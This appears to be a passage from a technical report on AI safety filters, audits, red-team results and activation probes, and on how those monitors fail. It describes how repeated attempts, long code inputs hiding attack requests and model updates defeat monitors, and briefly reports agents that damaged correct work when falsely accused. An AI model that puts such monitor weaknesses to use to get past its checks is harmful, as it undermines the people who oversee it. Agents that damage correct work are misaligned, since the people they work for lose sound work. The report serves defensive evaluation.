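The method is easiest to see with a more common problem. Suppose a shop's chatbot, also invented, gives wrong refund information in 5% of its answers. A judge reads a million answers and flags 6% of them. People label a random 2,000 of these answers and find that 100, or 5%, are wrong. In the same sample, the judge flags 90 of the wrong answers and 30 correct ones, or 6% in total. The judge's rate is 1 percentage point too high in the sample, so we subtract 1 point from its 6% for the full million and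 get a corrected estimate of 5%.

All of the methods give 5% here, but they differ in precision:

| Method | Approximate 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.96 percentage points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±0.69 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.62 |
| PPI++ | ±0.56 |

This agrees with a proof by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen formula in large samples. The proof assumes that people label a random sample of the same outputs that the judge reads.

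Lee and colleagues favor the Rogan-Gladen formula because that assumption can fail. If half of the answers in the shop's labelled set were wrong, the share of all answers flagged by the judge would be about 4 percentage points lower than the share flagged by people. Prediction-powered inference would add those 4 points to the 6% flag rate and give an estimate of about 10%. The Rogan-Gladen formula would still give 5%, because a different mix of right and wrong answers does not change the judge's recall or false positive rate.

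The choice between prediction-powered inference and the Rogan-Gladen formula therefore depends on how the company obtained its labels. Prediction-powered inference suits a random sample of recent traffic. The Rogan-Gladen formula suits a test set with extra harmful examples, but only if those examples are as difficult for the judge as real ones. Test sets often contain blunt requests that are easy to recognize, which makes the judge's measured recall too high.

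Accuracy estimates need further adjustments when earlier results determine which outputs are labelled next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications to AI evaluation assume a fixed sampling plan, although recent extensions allow adaptive labelling.

#### Using a judge to narrow the search

Neither correction can measure the hypothetical filter's 5 misses a day, even if the judge checks every released output. A judge with 99% specificity would wrongly flag about 100,000 of them. PPI++ would set λ to about 0.00005, giving the judge almost no weight and relying on a human-labelled sample that almost certainly contains no misses.

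The judge is more useful for deciding which outputs people should read. If it read all 50,000 outputs just below the threshold each day, it would flag about 500 harmless ones and 3.8 of the 4.2 misses. Reviewers would then read about 500 outputs a day instead of 10,000 and find about 114 misses a month instead of 25. Dividing the 3.8 misses found each day by the judge's 90% recall would give the same estimate of 4.2 a day.

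These figures assume that the judge is as accurate on outputs near the threshold as elsewhere, which is probably optimistic because many of those outputs will be borderline cases. Reviewing only the outputs that the judge flags also brings back verification bias, because reviewers never check the harmful outputs it misses. The company would need to measure the judge's recall on harmful outputs that reviewers found without its help.

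### Interpreting red-team results

Because harmful exchanges are rare, red-team tests create them deliberately. The tests show how well a filter resists the people who attack it, but successful attacks can be so rare that comparisons between systems remain uncertain.

Cunningham and colleagues recorded 1 serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts against their final system, compared with 13 in 695,000 for their version of the older design. The rate fell by 73%. At the older rate, however, the red-teamers would have found only about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. If vulnerabilities occur independently and at a constant rate, the number found follows a Poisson distribution:

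probability of 1 or fewer = e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 12%

A result this good would therefore happen about one time in eight even if the new system were no more secure. This calculation assumes the older rate is known exactly, but that rate is based on only 13 vulnerabilities. Allowing for that uncertainty raises the probability to about 15%.

The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs together, all of which use exchange classifiers. Red-teamers found 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts on them. If these designs were no more secure than the older one, a difference this large in their favor would occur about 4.5% of the time. The data therefore support the move to exchange classifiers better than they support the final system's apparent advantage over the other two.

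The researchers also report that nobody found a universal jailbreak (one that worked on all eight test questions) for the final system. Red-teamers had found four in the older design. If they found them at the same rate in the final system, there would be about a 32% chance of finding none in 198,000 attempts.

#### Differences between the tests

Attempts are not independent. A red-teamer who finds a promising approach will try many variations, and someone using automated tools can submit thousands of similar prompts. The researchers also counted every query from users whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, so the total probably contains some ordinary questions.

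The tests also used different models. The older design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems Claude Opus 4, and the final one Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers argue that changing the model made little difference to the first comparison, because earlier work found that the classifiers mattered most.

For the two most recent systems, the researchers also replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers sample questions with grading criteria, and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. The samples and the higher reward should have made successful attacks more likely. But the researchers also reduced the rewards for attacks that got answers to fewer questions. This may have given some red-teamers less reason to look for or report an attack that got answers to six of the eight, which still counted as a serious vulnerability.

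The count also depends on who takes part. The reward program had found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, but experts working outside it found some with considerable effort and automated tools. The program's results are better evidence about attackers with skills and incentives similar to its participants' than about the most capable attackers.

### Repeated attempts and OpenAI's 98.7% figure

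A filter that blocks almost every attack in a test may still let a persistent attacker through. OpenAI (2025) reports in the system card for its o3 and o4-mini models that red-teamers spent about 1,000 hours on the models and flagged 309 unsafe conversations. In OpenAI's simulation, the monitor that blocks dangerous biological and chemical answers missed 4 of these conversations, a recall of 98.7%.

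With only 4 misses, the true recall on conversations like these could be from about 96.7% to 99.6%. Recall also depends heavily on which conversations a company tests. On OpenAI's deliberately hard test, the ChatGPT agent monitor's recall was only 83.8%.

OpenAI acknowledges that the simulation did not include attackers who change their approach after the monitor blocks them. If each attempt had an independent 1.3% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 50 would succeed is:

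1 − 0.987⁵⁰ ≈ 48%

This figure is rough because the recall is uncertain. The probability would be below 20% if the recall were 99.6%, and about 81% if it were 96.7%.

The assumption that attempts are independent matters even more. If the monitor always gives the same verdict on the same request, 50 identical attempts have no better chance than one, and the probability stays at 1.3%. Real attackers would change their wording and learn from each block, which could raise their chances above 48%. The simulation provides little evidence about how quickly they would learn, because it replayed finished conversations in which red-teamers could not respond to a block.

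Audits can limit the number of attempts an attacker gets. If a company suspended an account after 10 blocks, an attacker whose attempts each had an independent 1.3% chance of success would succeed before the suspension about 12% of the time. Suspension protects less if attackers can open new accounts, since each one gives them another 10 attempts. OpenAI says it relies on additional human monitoring to deal with attackers who adapt.

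## Deciding what to filter and what to audit

How strict a filter should be depends partly on whether an audit can correct the mistakes the filter misses. The filter can be more lenient with mistakes that reviewers can reliably correct the next morning, but when nobody can correct a mistake afterwards, the company has to rely almost entirely on stopping it before release.

### A loss model for both checks

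The cost rule for a single filter weighed wrongful blocks against harmful releases. An audit reduces the cost of a release if it can undo some of the harm. With both checks, the expected daily loss is:

loss = H × (1 − r) × [R × (1 − a × u) − a × v] + G × f × B + C

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H, G | Harmful and harmless exchanges per day |
| r, f | The filter's recall and false positive rate |
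| R | Harm from one released harmful output if nobody intervenes |
| B | Cost of blocking one harmless exchange |
| a | The audit's recall on harmful outputs that the filter released |
| u | Share of the harm that the company can still undo when the audit finds the output |
| v | Later harm that one finding prevents |
| C | Daily cost of review, including mistakes such as wrongly suspended accounts |

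The filter releases H × (1 − r) harmful outputs a day, so an audit is worth its cost if:

H × (1 − r) × a × (u × R + v) > C

The v in this formula is the audit's second benefit. A finding can lead the company to close an account, correct the model or improve the filter, any of which may prevent later cases. An audit can therefore be worthwhile even if it comes too late to undo anything. Harm that the filter would have stopped anyway does not count toward v.

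The value of a is easy to get wrong. Suppose tests show that an audit finds 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges the invented service receives each day. The filter misses 5 of the 100. The 10 that the audit misses could include all 5 of these or none, so a could be anything from 0% to 100%. To measure it, the company has to test the audit on harmful outputs that got past the filter.

The formula also treats every harmful output as equally bad. A company should apply it separately to each kind of harm, since the best combination of checks for weapons instructions may be a poor one for billing errors.

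### How quickly harm becomes permanent

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for fully undoing an AI agent's action. There must be a complete record of the earlier state, whoever undoes the action must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. A backup meets only the first condition. A dangerous answer fails the third as soon as the user reads it.

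Even a private file can become harder to restore as people build on a mistake. In one test, an agent edited a file and someone else then changed it again. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the later work. Merging the versions kept the later work if the changes were in separate paragraphs, but did not resolve overlapping edits.

The best measurements of how much delay weakens moderation come from social media. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 2 million Facebook posts from US news sources around the time of the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. Posts received 90% of their comments, shares and reactions within 30 hours. In the weeks before the attack, the median removed post had been online for 21 hours, and removal prevented only about 21% of predicted engagement. On January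 12, Facebook began removing older posts, and those removals prevented less than 1%. The researchers could not tell whether Facebook or the publisher had deleted a post, and they may have missed posts that disappeared within a day.

Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, used platforms' own records to estimate how long illegal content stayed online. The average ranged from about 6 days on TikTok to 286 days on YouTube. They then simulated the spread of such content among about 10,000 accounts:

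- With an average delay of less than nine hours, removal reduced the spread by 95% to 100%.
- With an average delay of one day, it reduced the number of views and the number of people reached by only about 60%.
- Beyond about 46 days, it had almost no effect on how much illegal content was in users' feeds.

The simulation gives a more favorable result for a one-day delay than the Facebook data, but the two are not directly comparable. Removal times in the simulation varied randomly with an average of one day, so half of the posts were gone within about 17 hours. The simulation also counted views of all illegal posts, while the Facebook study counted engagement with removed posts.

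Platforms generally act within a day of being notified, so Truong and colleagues conclude that much of the delay occurs before anyone notices the content. An AI company should likewise measure an audit's delay from when the output was released. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack within a day of its own alert, but the attack had ended a week earlier.

The comparison with social media has limits. A post reaches more people over time, so removing it after a day still protects those who have not seen it. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, who sees it immediately and may keep a copy. So for dangerous instructions, u is close to zero even if an audit takes only minutes. But v may be larger for AI, because an AI company can correct the model that produced an output, while a platform cannot correct its users.

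### Three cases

The figures in these cases are all invented, and each case turns on a different term of the formula.

#### Dangerous instructions

Suppose all the harmful exchanges in the invented service involve dangerous instructions, so u is zero. Its current threshold implies that one harmful release is as bad as about 1,700 wrongful blocks. If a wrongful block costs 1 unit, the filter alone leaves a daily loss of:

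5 × 1,700 + 5,000 × 1 = 13,500

Without the filter, 100 harmful outputs would go out each day and the loss would be 170,000, however quickly auditors found them. An audit alone could match the filter only if closing accounts and deterring users cut the number of harmful outputs from 100 a day to about 8.

The audit is still useful behind the filter. In the previous section's judge-assisted review, people read about 500 outputs and found 3.8 of the day's 5 misses, so a is 76%. If each finding prevented one more release, the audit would save about 6,500 units a day, all of it through v. It would be worthwhile as long as checking each flagged output counted as less than about 13 wrongful blocks.

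#### A small bias in loan letters

A lender's chatbot writes 100,000 letters a month, half of them to women, explaining why the lender rejected the recipient's loan application. The right to ask for a human review appears in 70% of the letters to men but only 66% of the letters to women with similar finances. If the chatbot mentioned this right to women as often as it does to men, about 2,000 more women would learn of it each month.

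None of the letters contains a false statement. About 17,000 of the letters to women omit the right to a review, and nothing in them shows which 2,000 omissions are due to the bias. A filter that checks one letter at a time can't detect the bias, so r is zero. The lender could program a filter to require the sentence about reviews, but someone would have to discover the problem first.

An audit could discover the pattern by comparing the averages for letters to men and letters to women. With about 2,100 of each, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large at the usual 5% significance level. Here, a is the chance of detecting the pattern rather than the share of individual letters found.

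The lender could then write again to everyone whose letter left out the right to a review. If 80% of them still had time to request one, this would help about 1,600 of the 2,000 women affected that month. Correcting the chatbot would help another 2,000 every month afterwards. The filter's recall is too low for it to be used here, and most of the audit's value comes from preventing later cases.

#### A refund that can be cancelled

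A retailer's AI agent issues 20,000 refunds a day and sends 20 of them to the wrong person. The retailer can cancel a refund for an hour, after which a wrong one costs it $500. A filter would stop 80% of the wrong refunds, but would also block 1% of the correct ones, or about 200 a day, at a cost of $20 each. The filter alone would leave a daily loss of:

4 × $500 + 200 × $20 = $6,000

An audit costs $1,000 a day and finds 90% of the wrong refunds. Suppose its delays follow an exponential distribution, the shape that Truong and colleagues fitted to removal times. If the average delay is d minutes, the share of findings that arrive within the hour is:

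u = 1 − e^(−60/d)

| Average delay | Findings within the hour (u) | Daily loss with the audit alone |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 86% | about $3,200 |
| 1 hour | 63% | about $5,300 |
| 2 hours | 39% | about $7,500 |
| 24 hours | 4% | about $10,600 |

The choice here depends on the audit's average delay, which affects u. The audit is cheaper than the filter if that delay is below about 74 minutes. With an average delay of 30 minutes, adding the filter to the audit would raise the loss from $3,200 to about $5,400, because the filter's wrongful blocks would cost $4,000, more than it would save by stopping extra mistakes.

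### When to hold an action for review

The retailer could also hold flagged refunds until a person has checked them. Suppose each check costs $7, including the cost of the delay, and reviewers always decide correctly. The filter would flag about 216 refunds a day, so the checks would cost about $1,500. The 4 wrong refunds it missed would cost another $2,000.

Holding costs about $3,500 in total, much less than blocking every flagged refund. It also costs less than the audit if the audit's average delay is more than about 34 minutes. If the retailer couldn't cancel refunds at all, holding would be by far the best of the three options.

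More generally, suppose an action has a probability p of being harmful and holding it costs h. Leaving v aside, holding is the cheapest choice when:

h < (1 − p) × B and h < p × R × (1 − a × u)

For refunds that the retailer can't cancel, this means holding those with a probability of error between 1.4% and 65%, releasing those below that range, and blocking those above it. Holding is less attractive for a chatbot, because a user who waits several minutes for an answer may be almost as unhappy as one who receives a refusal.

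Designers of AI agents disagree about how often people should check actions in advance. *GoEX* (2024) proposes letting agents act first and having people evaluate the results, with ways to undo actions and limit damage. *Parallax* (2026) recommends saving the earlier state before destructive local actions, but requiring human approval before irreversible external ones, which can include sending an email. The loss model supports each approach for different values of u.

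Holding only irreversible actions would rarely interrupt agents if few of their actions are irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions between people and agents, and only a tiny fraction of the agents' actions had irreversible consequences, according to dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*.

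Identifying those actions is harder. Waghmare and Sufi applied a set of approval rules to recordings of 2,158 agent runs. The rules would have required approval for the harmful action in all 29 attacks where the researchers could identify one, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes data. But they would also have required approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs, or for more than a fifth of the agents' actions. People who receive that many requests may start approving them without reading them. The researchers did not rerun the agents, so they could not measure how many attacks the rules would have prevented.

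*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested interventions on running agents. When falsely accused of making mistakes, some agents damaged correct work. A gate that intercepted irreversible actions reduced this "over-correction" by about 72%.

Undoing an agent's work can cause new problems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes research showing that an agent restored to an earlier state may repeat an external action. It could pay the same bill twice, for example. The Cordon system avoids some of these problems by holding an agent's external actions in an outbox until they pass checks.

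### Prevention and liability in economics

Economists have long studied a similar choice between safety rules, which apply before an accident, and liability for harm, which applies afterwards. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, later published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984, identifies four factors that should decide between them:

- whether the authorities or private parties know more about the risk
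- whether those responsible could pay for the harm
- whether they would face a lawsuit
- how much each system costs to run

He develops the argument mathematically in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A party spends x on taking care, and an accident that causes harm h then happens with probability P(x). The best level of care for society minimizes x + P(x) × h. If liability is the only control, the party instead minimizes:

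x + P(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here q is the probability of a lawsuit and y is the value of the party's assets. If q is less than 1 or y is less than the harm h, the party does not expect to pay for all the harm and takes too little care. A regulator can require more care, but does not know how much harm each party could do, so it has to set the same standard for everyone.

Shavell finds that using both a safety standard and liability is often best, and that the standard should then usually be lower than it would be without liability. In his numerical example, the best standard without liability requires each party to spend $86.12 on care. If parties have assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of being sued, the best standard falls to $70, because the more dangerous parties choose to exceed it. With assets of $60,000 and a 50% chance of being sued, it stays at $86.12 and liability adds nothing.

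The same reasoning applies to a filter's threshold, with *a* in a similar role to the chance of a lawsuit and *u* in a similar role to the ability to pay. If an audit could undo half of the harm from the outputs the invented service releases, a harmful release would be as bad as 850 wrongful blocks instead of 1,700. The best threshold would rise from 3.29 to about 3.43. The service would then wrongly block about 3,000 exchanges a day instead of 5,000, and release 7 harmful ones instead of 5.

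The analogy is weaker for deterrence, which is largely how liability works. The prospect of an audit does not make a model more careful. It can deter users, but it does little to deter someone who can easily open another account, just as liability does little to deter a company with no assets.

Liability also depends on victims taking action. Shavell points out that if harm is spread thinly over many people, none of them may find it worthwhile to sue, which he treats as a reason for regulation. With the loan letters, thinly spread harm is instead a reason to audit, because an audit can find the harm by adding up cases that no victim would notice, while a filter can't.

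Filtering and auditing also differ in cost. Shavell (2012) argues that enforcement triggered by harm is cheaper than routine inspection and can therefore examine behavior in more detail. This applies to investigations that follow a complaint, but not to routine audits, which have to search through millions of harmless exchanges. Prevention can be much cheaper for AI than in other settings. In *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003), Shavell uses a police officer in every car as an example of prevention that would cost far too much. The software equivalent is a probe that reads every exchange, which adds very little to the cost of running a model.

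### Arguments for relying mainly on one check

The best argument for filtering is that it prevents irreversible harm without relying on anyone to act later. An audit can do little about a user the company can't identify. Shavell gives the example of a reservoir, where building a fence makes more sense than threatening polluters with fines if they are hard to catch.

Cunningham and colleagues measured a low flag rate on live traffic. This weakens the usual objection that filters block too many legitimate requests, at least for severe harms that a classifier can recognize from a single conversation. It is much weaker evidence about filters for harms that depend on context, such as defamation.

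The best argument for auditing is that a false alarm does not deprive the user of an answer, and that auditors have time to gather more evidence. Truong and colleagues warn that tight deadlines for removing posts can lead platforms to remove legal ones, and recommend immediate removal only in obvious cases. They note that France's Constitutional Council struck down a law with strict deadlines partly because platforms would not have had time to wait for a judge's decision.

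Audits also help establish who is responsible. Alamdari and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which Air Canada was found responsible for its chatbot's false statements. A company facing such a claim needs a record of what the chatbot told the customer, and the customer needs a way to challenge the company's account.

However, the threat of later punishment can discourage useful work. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that because the risk of lawsuits can deter valuable innovation, complying with safety standards set in advance should sometimes reduce or replace liability. Similarly, a biologist might avoid an AI service that could suspend her account over an answer its own filter had allowed.

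### Shared blind spots

An audit adds little protection if it misses the same outputs as the filter. If the invented service's filter misses 5% of harmful exchanges and its audit misses 10%, and their misses are independent, only 0.5% will get past both. But if their misses have a correlation of 0.3, about 2.5% will. The audit would then catch only about 51% of the harmful exchanges the filter missed, although it would still catch 90% of all harmful exchanges.

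The filter and the audit can miss the same harmful outputs for several reasons. If auditors choose what to read using the filter's scores, they will rarely see a harmful output that the filter scored as harmless. If the filter and the judge are built from the same base model, a disguised harmful output that gets past one may also get past the other. Shared training labels can cause the same problem even when the models differ. If the people who labelled the examples thought a certain kind of financial advice was harmless, both classifiers will learn to treat it as harmless.

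A second check helps more when it uses different evidence than when it judges the same text again, as Cunningham and colleagues found when they paired a probe with a text classifier. An audit can also use evidence the filter never had, such as customer complaints, bank records or the results of an agent's actions. It should include some randomly chosen outputs, and its reviewers should sometimes look for harms that the written policy does not mention.

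### What blocking hides

Blocking an output also prevents the company from learning what would have happened next. If a filter stops an answer after two sentences, the company can't tell from the log whether the rest would have been dangerous. Even with the full answer, nobody would know whether the user would have acted on it. This makes R hard to estimate for the outputs the filter is supposed to stop.

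Social media research has the same problem. Goldstein and colleagues could not study posts that Facebook blocked before publication, because the company's transparency tool did not include them. Truong and colleagues used a database that contains only content that platforms detected and acted on.

A company can recover some of this evidence by letting the model finish a blocked answer without showing it to the user. This uses extra computing power and leaves potentially dangerous text in the log, so the company has to restrict access to the log.

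If an action is reversible, the company can also run a small experiment. The retailer could let a random 1 in 20 of its flagged refunds go ahead and check each one within the hour. About 11 a day would go through, and fewer than one of those would be wrong. The retailer would learn how customers responded and how often its filter was right. An AI company should not do this with weapons instructions, because it could not take them back.

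Suspending an account hides evidence too. The company can see that the account has stopped sending harmful requests, but not whether its owner has opened another account or moved to a different service. This makes v hard to measure, even though it may be the main reason for running the audit.

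## How a change of model lowers a classifier's accuracy

A filter's recall and false positive rate can change when a company replaces the model, gives it new instructions or tools, or lets it accept longer inputs, even if the classifier and its threshold stay the same.

Suppose the invented service replaces its model and keeps its filter. The new model gives more technical detail, so harmless exchanges score 0.5 higher on average. Its harmful answers are also worded less like the classifier's training examples, so harmful exchanges score 1 lower. The spread of the scores and the threshold of 3.29 stay the same.

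| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Average harmless score | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average harmful score | 4.93 | 3.93 |
| Harmless exchanges blocked per day | about 5,000 | about 26,000 |
| Harmful exchanges released per day | 5 | 26 |
| Recall | 95% | 74% |
| False positive rate | 0.05% | 0.26% |
| Precision | 1.9% | 0.3% |

If one harmful release is as bad as 1,700 wrongful blocks, the filter's daily loss rises from 13,500 to about 70,000.

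The number of wrongful blocks rises fivefold because the threshold is far out in the tail of the harmless scores, where a small shift changes the false positive rate by a large factor. With a threshold of 1, the same shift of 0.5 would almost double the rate. Filters for rare harms need thresholds far out in the tail, so they are especially sensitive to a change of model.

Many studies measure a classifier by its *ROC-AUC* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful exchange scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUC does not depend on a threshold, so it can stay high despite the kind of damage shown in the table. In the invented service, it falls only from 0.9998 to about 0.992, and someone who looked only at the AUC would conclude that the new model had hardly affected the filter.

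### Kinds of shift

Let x be an exchange and y its correct label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. P(x) describes how often each kind of exchange occurs, P(y) how common each label is, and P(y | x) how likely a given exchange is to be harmful. *Distribution shift* is a difference, in any of these three, between the data a classifier was built on and the data it now receives.

In *covariate shift*, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. For example, a new model might answer chemistry questions with long numbered procedures, where the old one wrote short paragraphs. Any given text is as harmful as before, but the classifier may score many of the new model's texts inaccurately because they are unlike its training examples.

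In *label shift*, P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. For example, a new model may refuse more dangerous requests, so that harmful exchanges become rarer but the remaining ones look the same as before. The filter's recall and false positive rate stay the same, but its precision changes. If harmful exchanges in the invented service fell from 100 a day to 20, the original filter would still catch 95% of them, but its precision would drop from 1.9% to about 0.4%.

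In *concept shift*, P(y | x) itself changes, so the same text needs a different label. When a chatbot without tools writes "I have sent the payment", the statement is false but no money moves. Once the company connects the model to a bank account, the same statement may mean that the model made an unauthorized transfer. A policy change has a similar effect. When Anthropic began letting users of Fable 5.1 search for software flaws, some exchanges that had been violations became acceptable.

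Probes can fail in a fourth way because their input is φ(x), the activations that the guarded model computes from x. A new model computes different activations from the same text, so the probe's score can change even if P(x), P(y) and P(y | x) all stay the same.

Suppose a probe takes two numbers as input and uses the first as its score. In the old model, harmful texts have average activations of (4, 0) and harmless ones (0, 0). The new model represents the same distinction in a direction rotated by 60 degrees, so the average for harmful texts becomes about (2, 3.5). The two groups are as far apart as before, and a new probe could separate them equally well. But the old probe still uses only the first number, so its average score for harmful texts falls from 4 to 2.

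Replacing a model usually causes several of these shifts at once, because the new model writes different answers and computes different activations. In the invented service, label shift alone could not explain the figures, because it would have left recall and the false positive rate unchanged.

### Longer inputs to the same model

*Covariate shift* can be severe even when the guarded model stays the same. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tested probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with much longer inputs than most of the probes were trained on. Only the inputs shifted, so the results do not show what happens when a company replaces its model. But a company would cause the same shift by raising the limit on the length of its users' inputs.

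The researchers trained most of the probes and set all the thresholds on short texts. They then hid requests for help with cyberattacks in very long inputs made up mostly of code, placing each request at the beginning, at the end or just before the last block of code. They built harmless inputs in a similar way, and these averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
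|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest average over 10-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Design found by automated search | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
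| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The long tests differed from the short ones in their attack requests as well as their length. Length was almost certainly the main difference, because other probes caught nearly all of the same long attacks.

The linear probe failed because it averages its scores over every token. If a request of 100 tokens scored 10 at each token and the surrounding 899,900 tokens of code scored −2, the average would be about −1.999, almost the same as for code with no request in it. An *attention probe* learns to give some tokens more weight than others. This helps, but even if each request token had 100 times the weight of a code token, the request would have only about 1% of the total weight.

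The repaired designs use the highest score they find, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute it. But a long harmless text has many more chances to produce a high score by accident, and one version of MultiMax flagged 82% of the long harmless inputs. Using the highest average over a window of 10 tokens reduces this problem, because a single stray token is not enough to trigger a flag.

Training on long inputs also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The activations for inputs of up to a million tokens did not fit in the chips' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out. The automated search, using Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, found a design that did almost as well overall without any long training examples, with a weighted error of 2.53% compared with 2.38% for the probe trained on long inputs.

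A separate language model can also have trouble with long inputs. In the table, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which read the text itself, missed more than half of the long attacks, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better on long attacks than on short ones.

Solving the length problem did not make the probes robust to other shifts. The 10-token design, which the researchers selected for further experiments, missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. A company therefore has to test its probes against each kind of shift it expects.

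### Simulated changes in activations

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) give an often-repeated warning about changing models in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained a simple classifier to recognize toxic comments from a model's *embeddings*, here the activations at the last token of each comment, scaled to a length of 1. The classifier's AUC was 0.85 to 0.90 at first, but fell to about 0.50, no better than guessing, when they altered the embeddings slightly to simulate a model update.

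The classifier's confidence also stayed high, falling only from 85% to 73% on average, and it made 72% of its errors with a confidence above 80%. This happens because random noise pushes scores up or down without bringing them closer to the boundary between harmful and harmless. Many scores therefore end up on the wrong side but far from the boundary, where the classifier's confidence is high.

The abstract's claim that a drift of about 1 degree was enough to cause this collapse does not match the paper's description of the experiment. If the claim were true, almost any model update could disable a probe.

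For the main test, the researchers added random noise to every coordinate of the embedding, with a standard deviation of 0.02. That looks small, but an embedding has 896 coordinates, and the total length of the noise grows with the square root of that number:

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6

The embedding has a length of 1, and random noise in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to it. The angle between the old and new embeddings is therefore about arctan(0.6), or 31 degrees. For an angle of 1 degree, the noise in each coordinate would have to be about 34 times smaller.

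The appendix tries to explain the collapse with an estimate of signal and noise, but this estimate also implies a milder effect than the one observed. It puts a typical score at about 1 and the standard deviation of the noise at about 0.6, which would flip about one verdict in 20. The real effect was probably larger because the classifier divides each coordinate by its usual spread before scoring, which magnifies the noise in coordinates that normally vary little.

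The paper also tested two other types of drift. One adds the same vector, of length 0.02, to every embedding. This does produce an angle of about 1 degree, but it moves all the scores by almost the same amount, so their order should hardly change and the AUC should stay close to its original value. Sahoo and colleagues nevertheless report that all three types of drift lowered the AUC to between 46% and 52% at the largest size. For the added vector, this result does not follow from the published formula, so the experiment may have differed from its description.

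The last type is a rotation, which is 1.8 degrees for a drift of 0.02. A rotation can change the order of the scores, so it could reduce accuracy. However, the text gives separate figures for rotation only at the largest drift, where the angle is at least 9 degrees.

Real updates also differ from the random noise, which was drawn separately for each comment. A new model applies the same changed weights to every text, so similar texts tend to shift in similar ways. The researchers acknowledge in their appendix that their simulation "may not reflect real model update drift mechanisms", and they list the size of drift in production as an open question.

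The paper also claims that training a model to follow instructions makes toxic comments harder to separate from harmless ones. But the two models it compared had 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, so the difference in size could explain some or all of this result. The paper does show that a classifier can stop working and still give confident scores, but not how often real updates break one.

### Probes on real updated models

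Two later studies tested frozen probes on models that had actually changed. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data and requests that the model should refuse. Duan then updated the models in 12 ways and ran the same probes on the new activations.

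Fine-tuning lowered accuracy far more often than *quantization*, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that the model costs less to run. Quantization lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of 840 tests. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method, and left about one probe in seven with an AUC below 0.70. Duan attributes this to fine-tuning being meant to change what the model does, whereas quantization is meant to preserve it.

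Some probes were much more fragile than others. Across all the updates, the share with a large drop was 57% for personal data, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for requests the model should refuse. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions had trained the models to handle personal data differently, which may partly explain the 57%.

The updated model's activations usually still contained the information that the probes needed. In 42 cases, Duan trained a new probe on the updated model's activations, and the median new probe recovered 98% of the lost AUC. The same thing happens in the two-number example above, where harmful and harmless texts still differ, but in another direction.

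Most of the probes read only the user's prompt, whereas an output filter reads the model's response. Duan compared the two in a small additional test of 12 cases, where the AUC fell by 0.082 for probes reading the response and by 0.030 for those reading the prompt. Twelve cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that results from prompts may understate the drop for outputs.

#### What happens at a fixed threshold

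A company with a working filter most needs to know how it will perform at its current threshold, which the AUC does not measure. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this for 16 updates between publicly released models. They trained a probe for harmful prompts on each older model and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Then they ran the same probe at the same threshold on the newer model.

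They tested two of the updates on a second dataset, which made 18 tests in all. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 tests, fell by more than half in one, and stayed between those limits in seven. The AUC never changed by more than 0.006. A selection of the results shows how widely they varied:

| Update | False positive rate, new ÷ old | Recall, old → new | AUC, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
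| Mistral 7B, base model to instruction-tuned | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base model to instruction-tuned | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 2.3 | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini | 1.2 | 73% → 74% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
| Tulu 3 8B, last training step | 0.9 | 83% → 81% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
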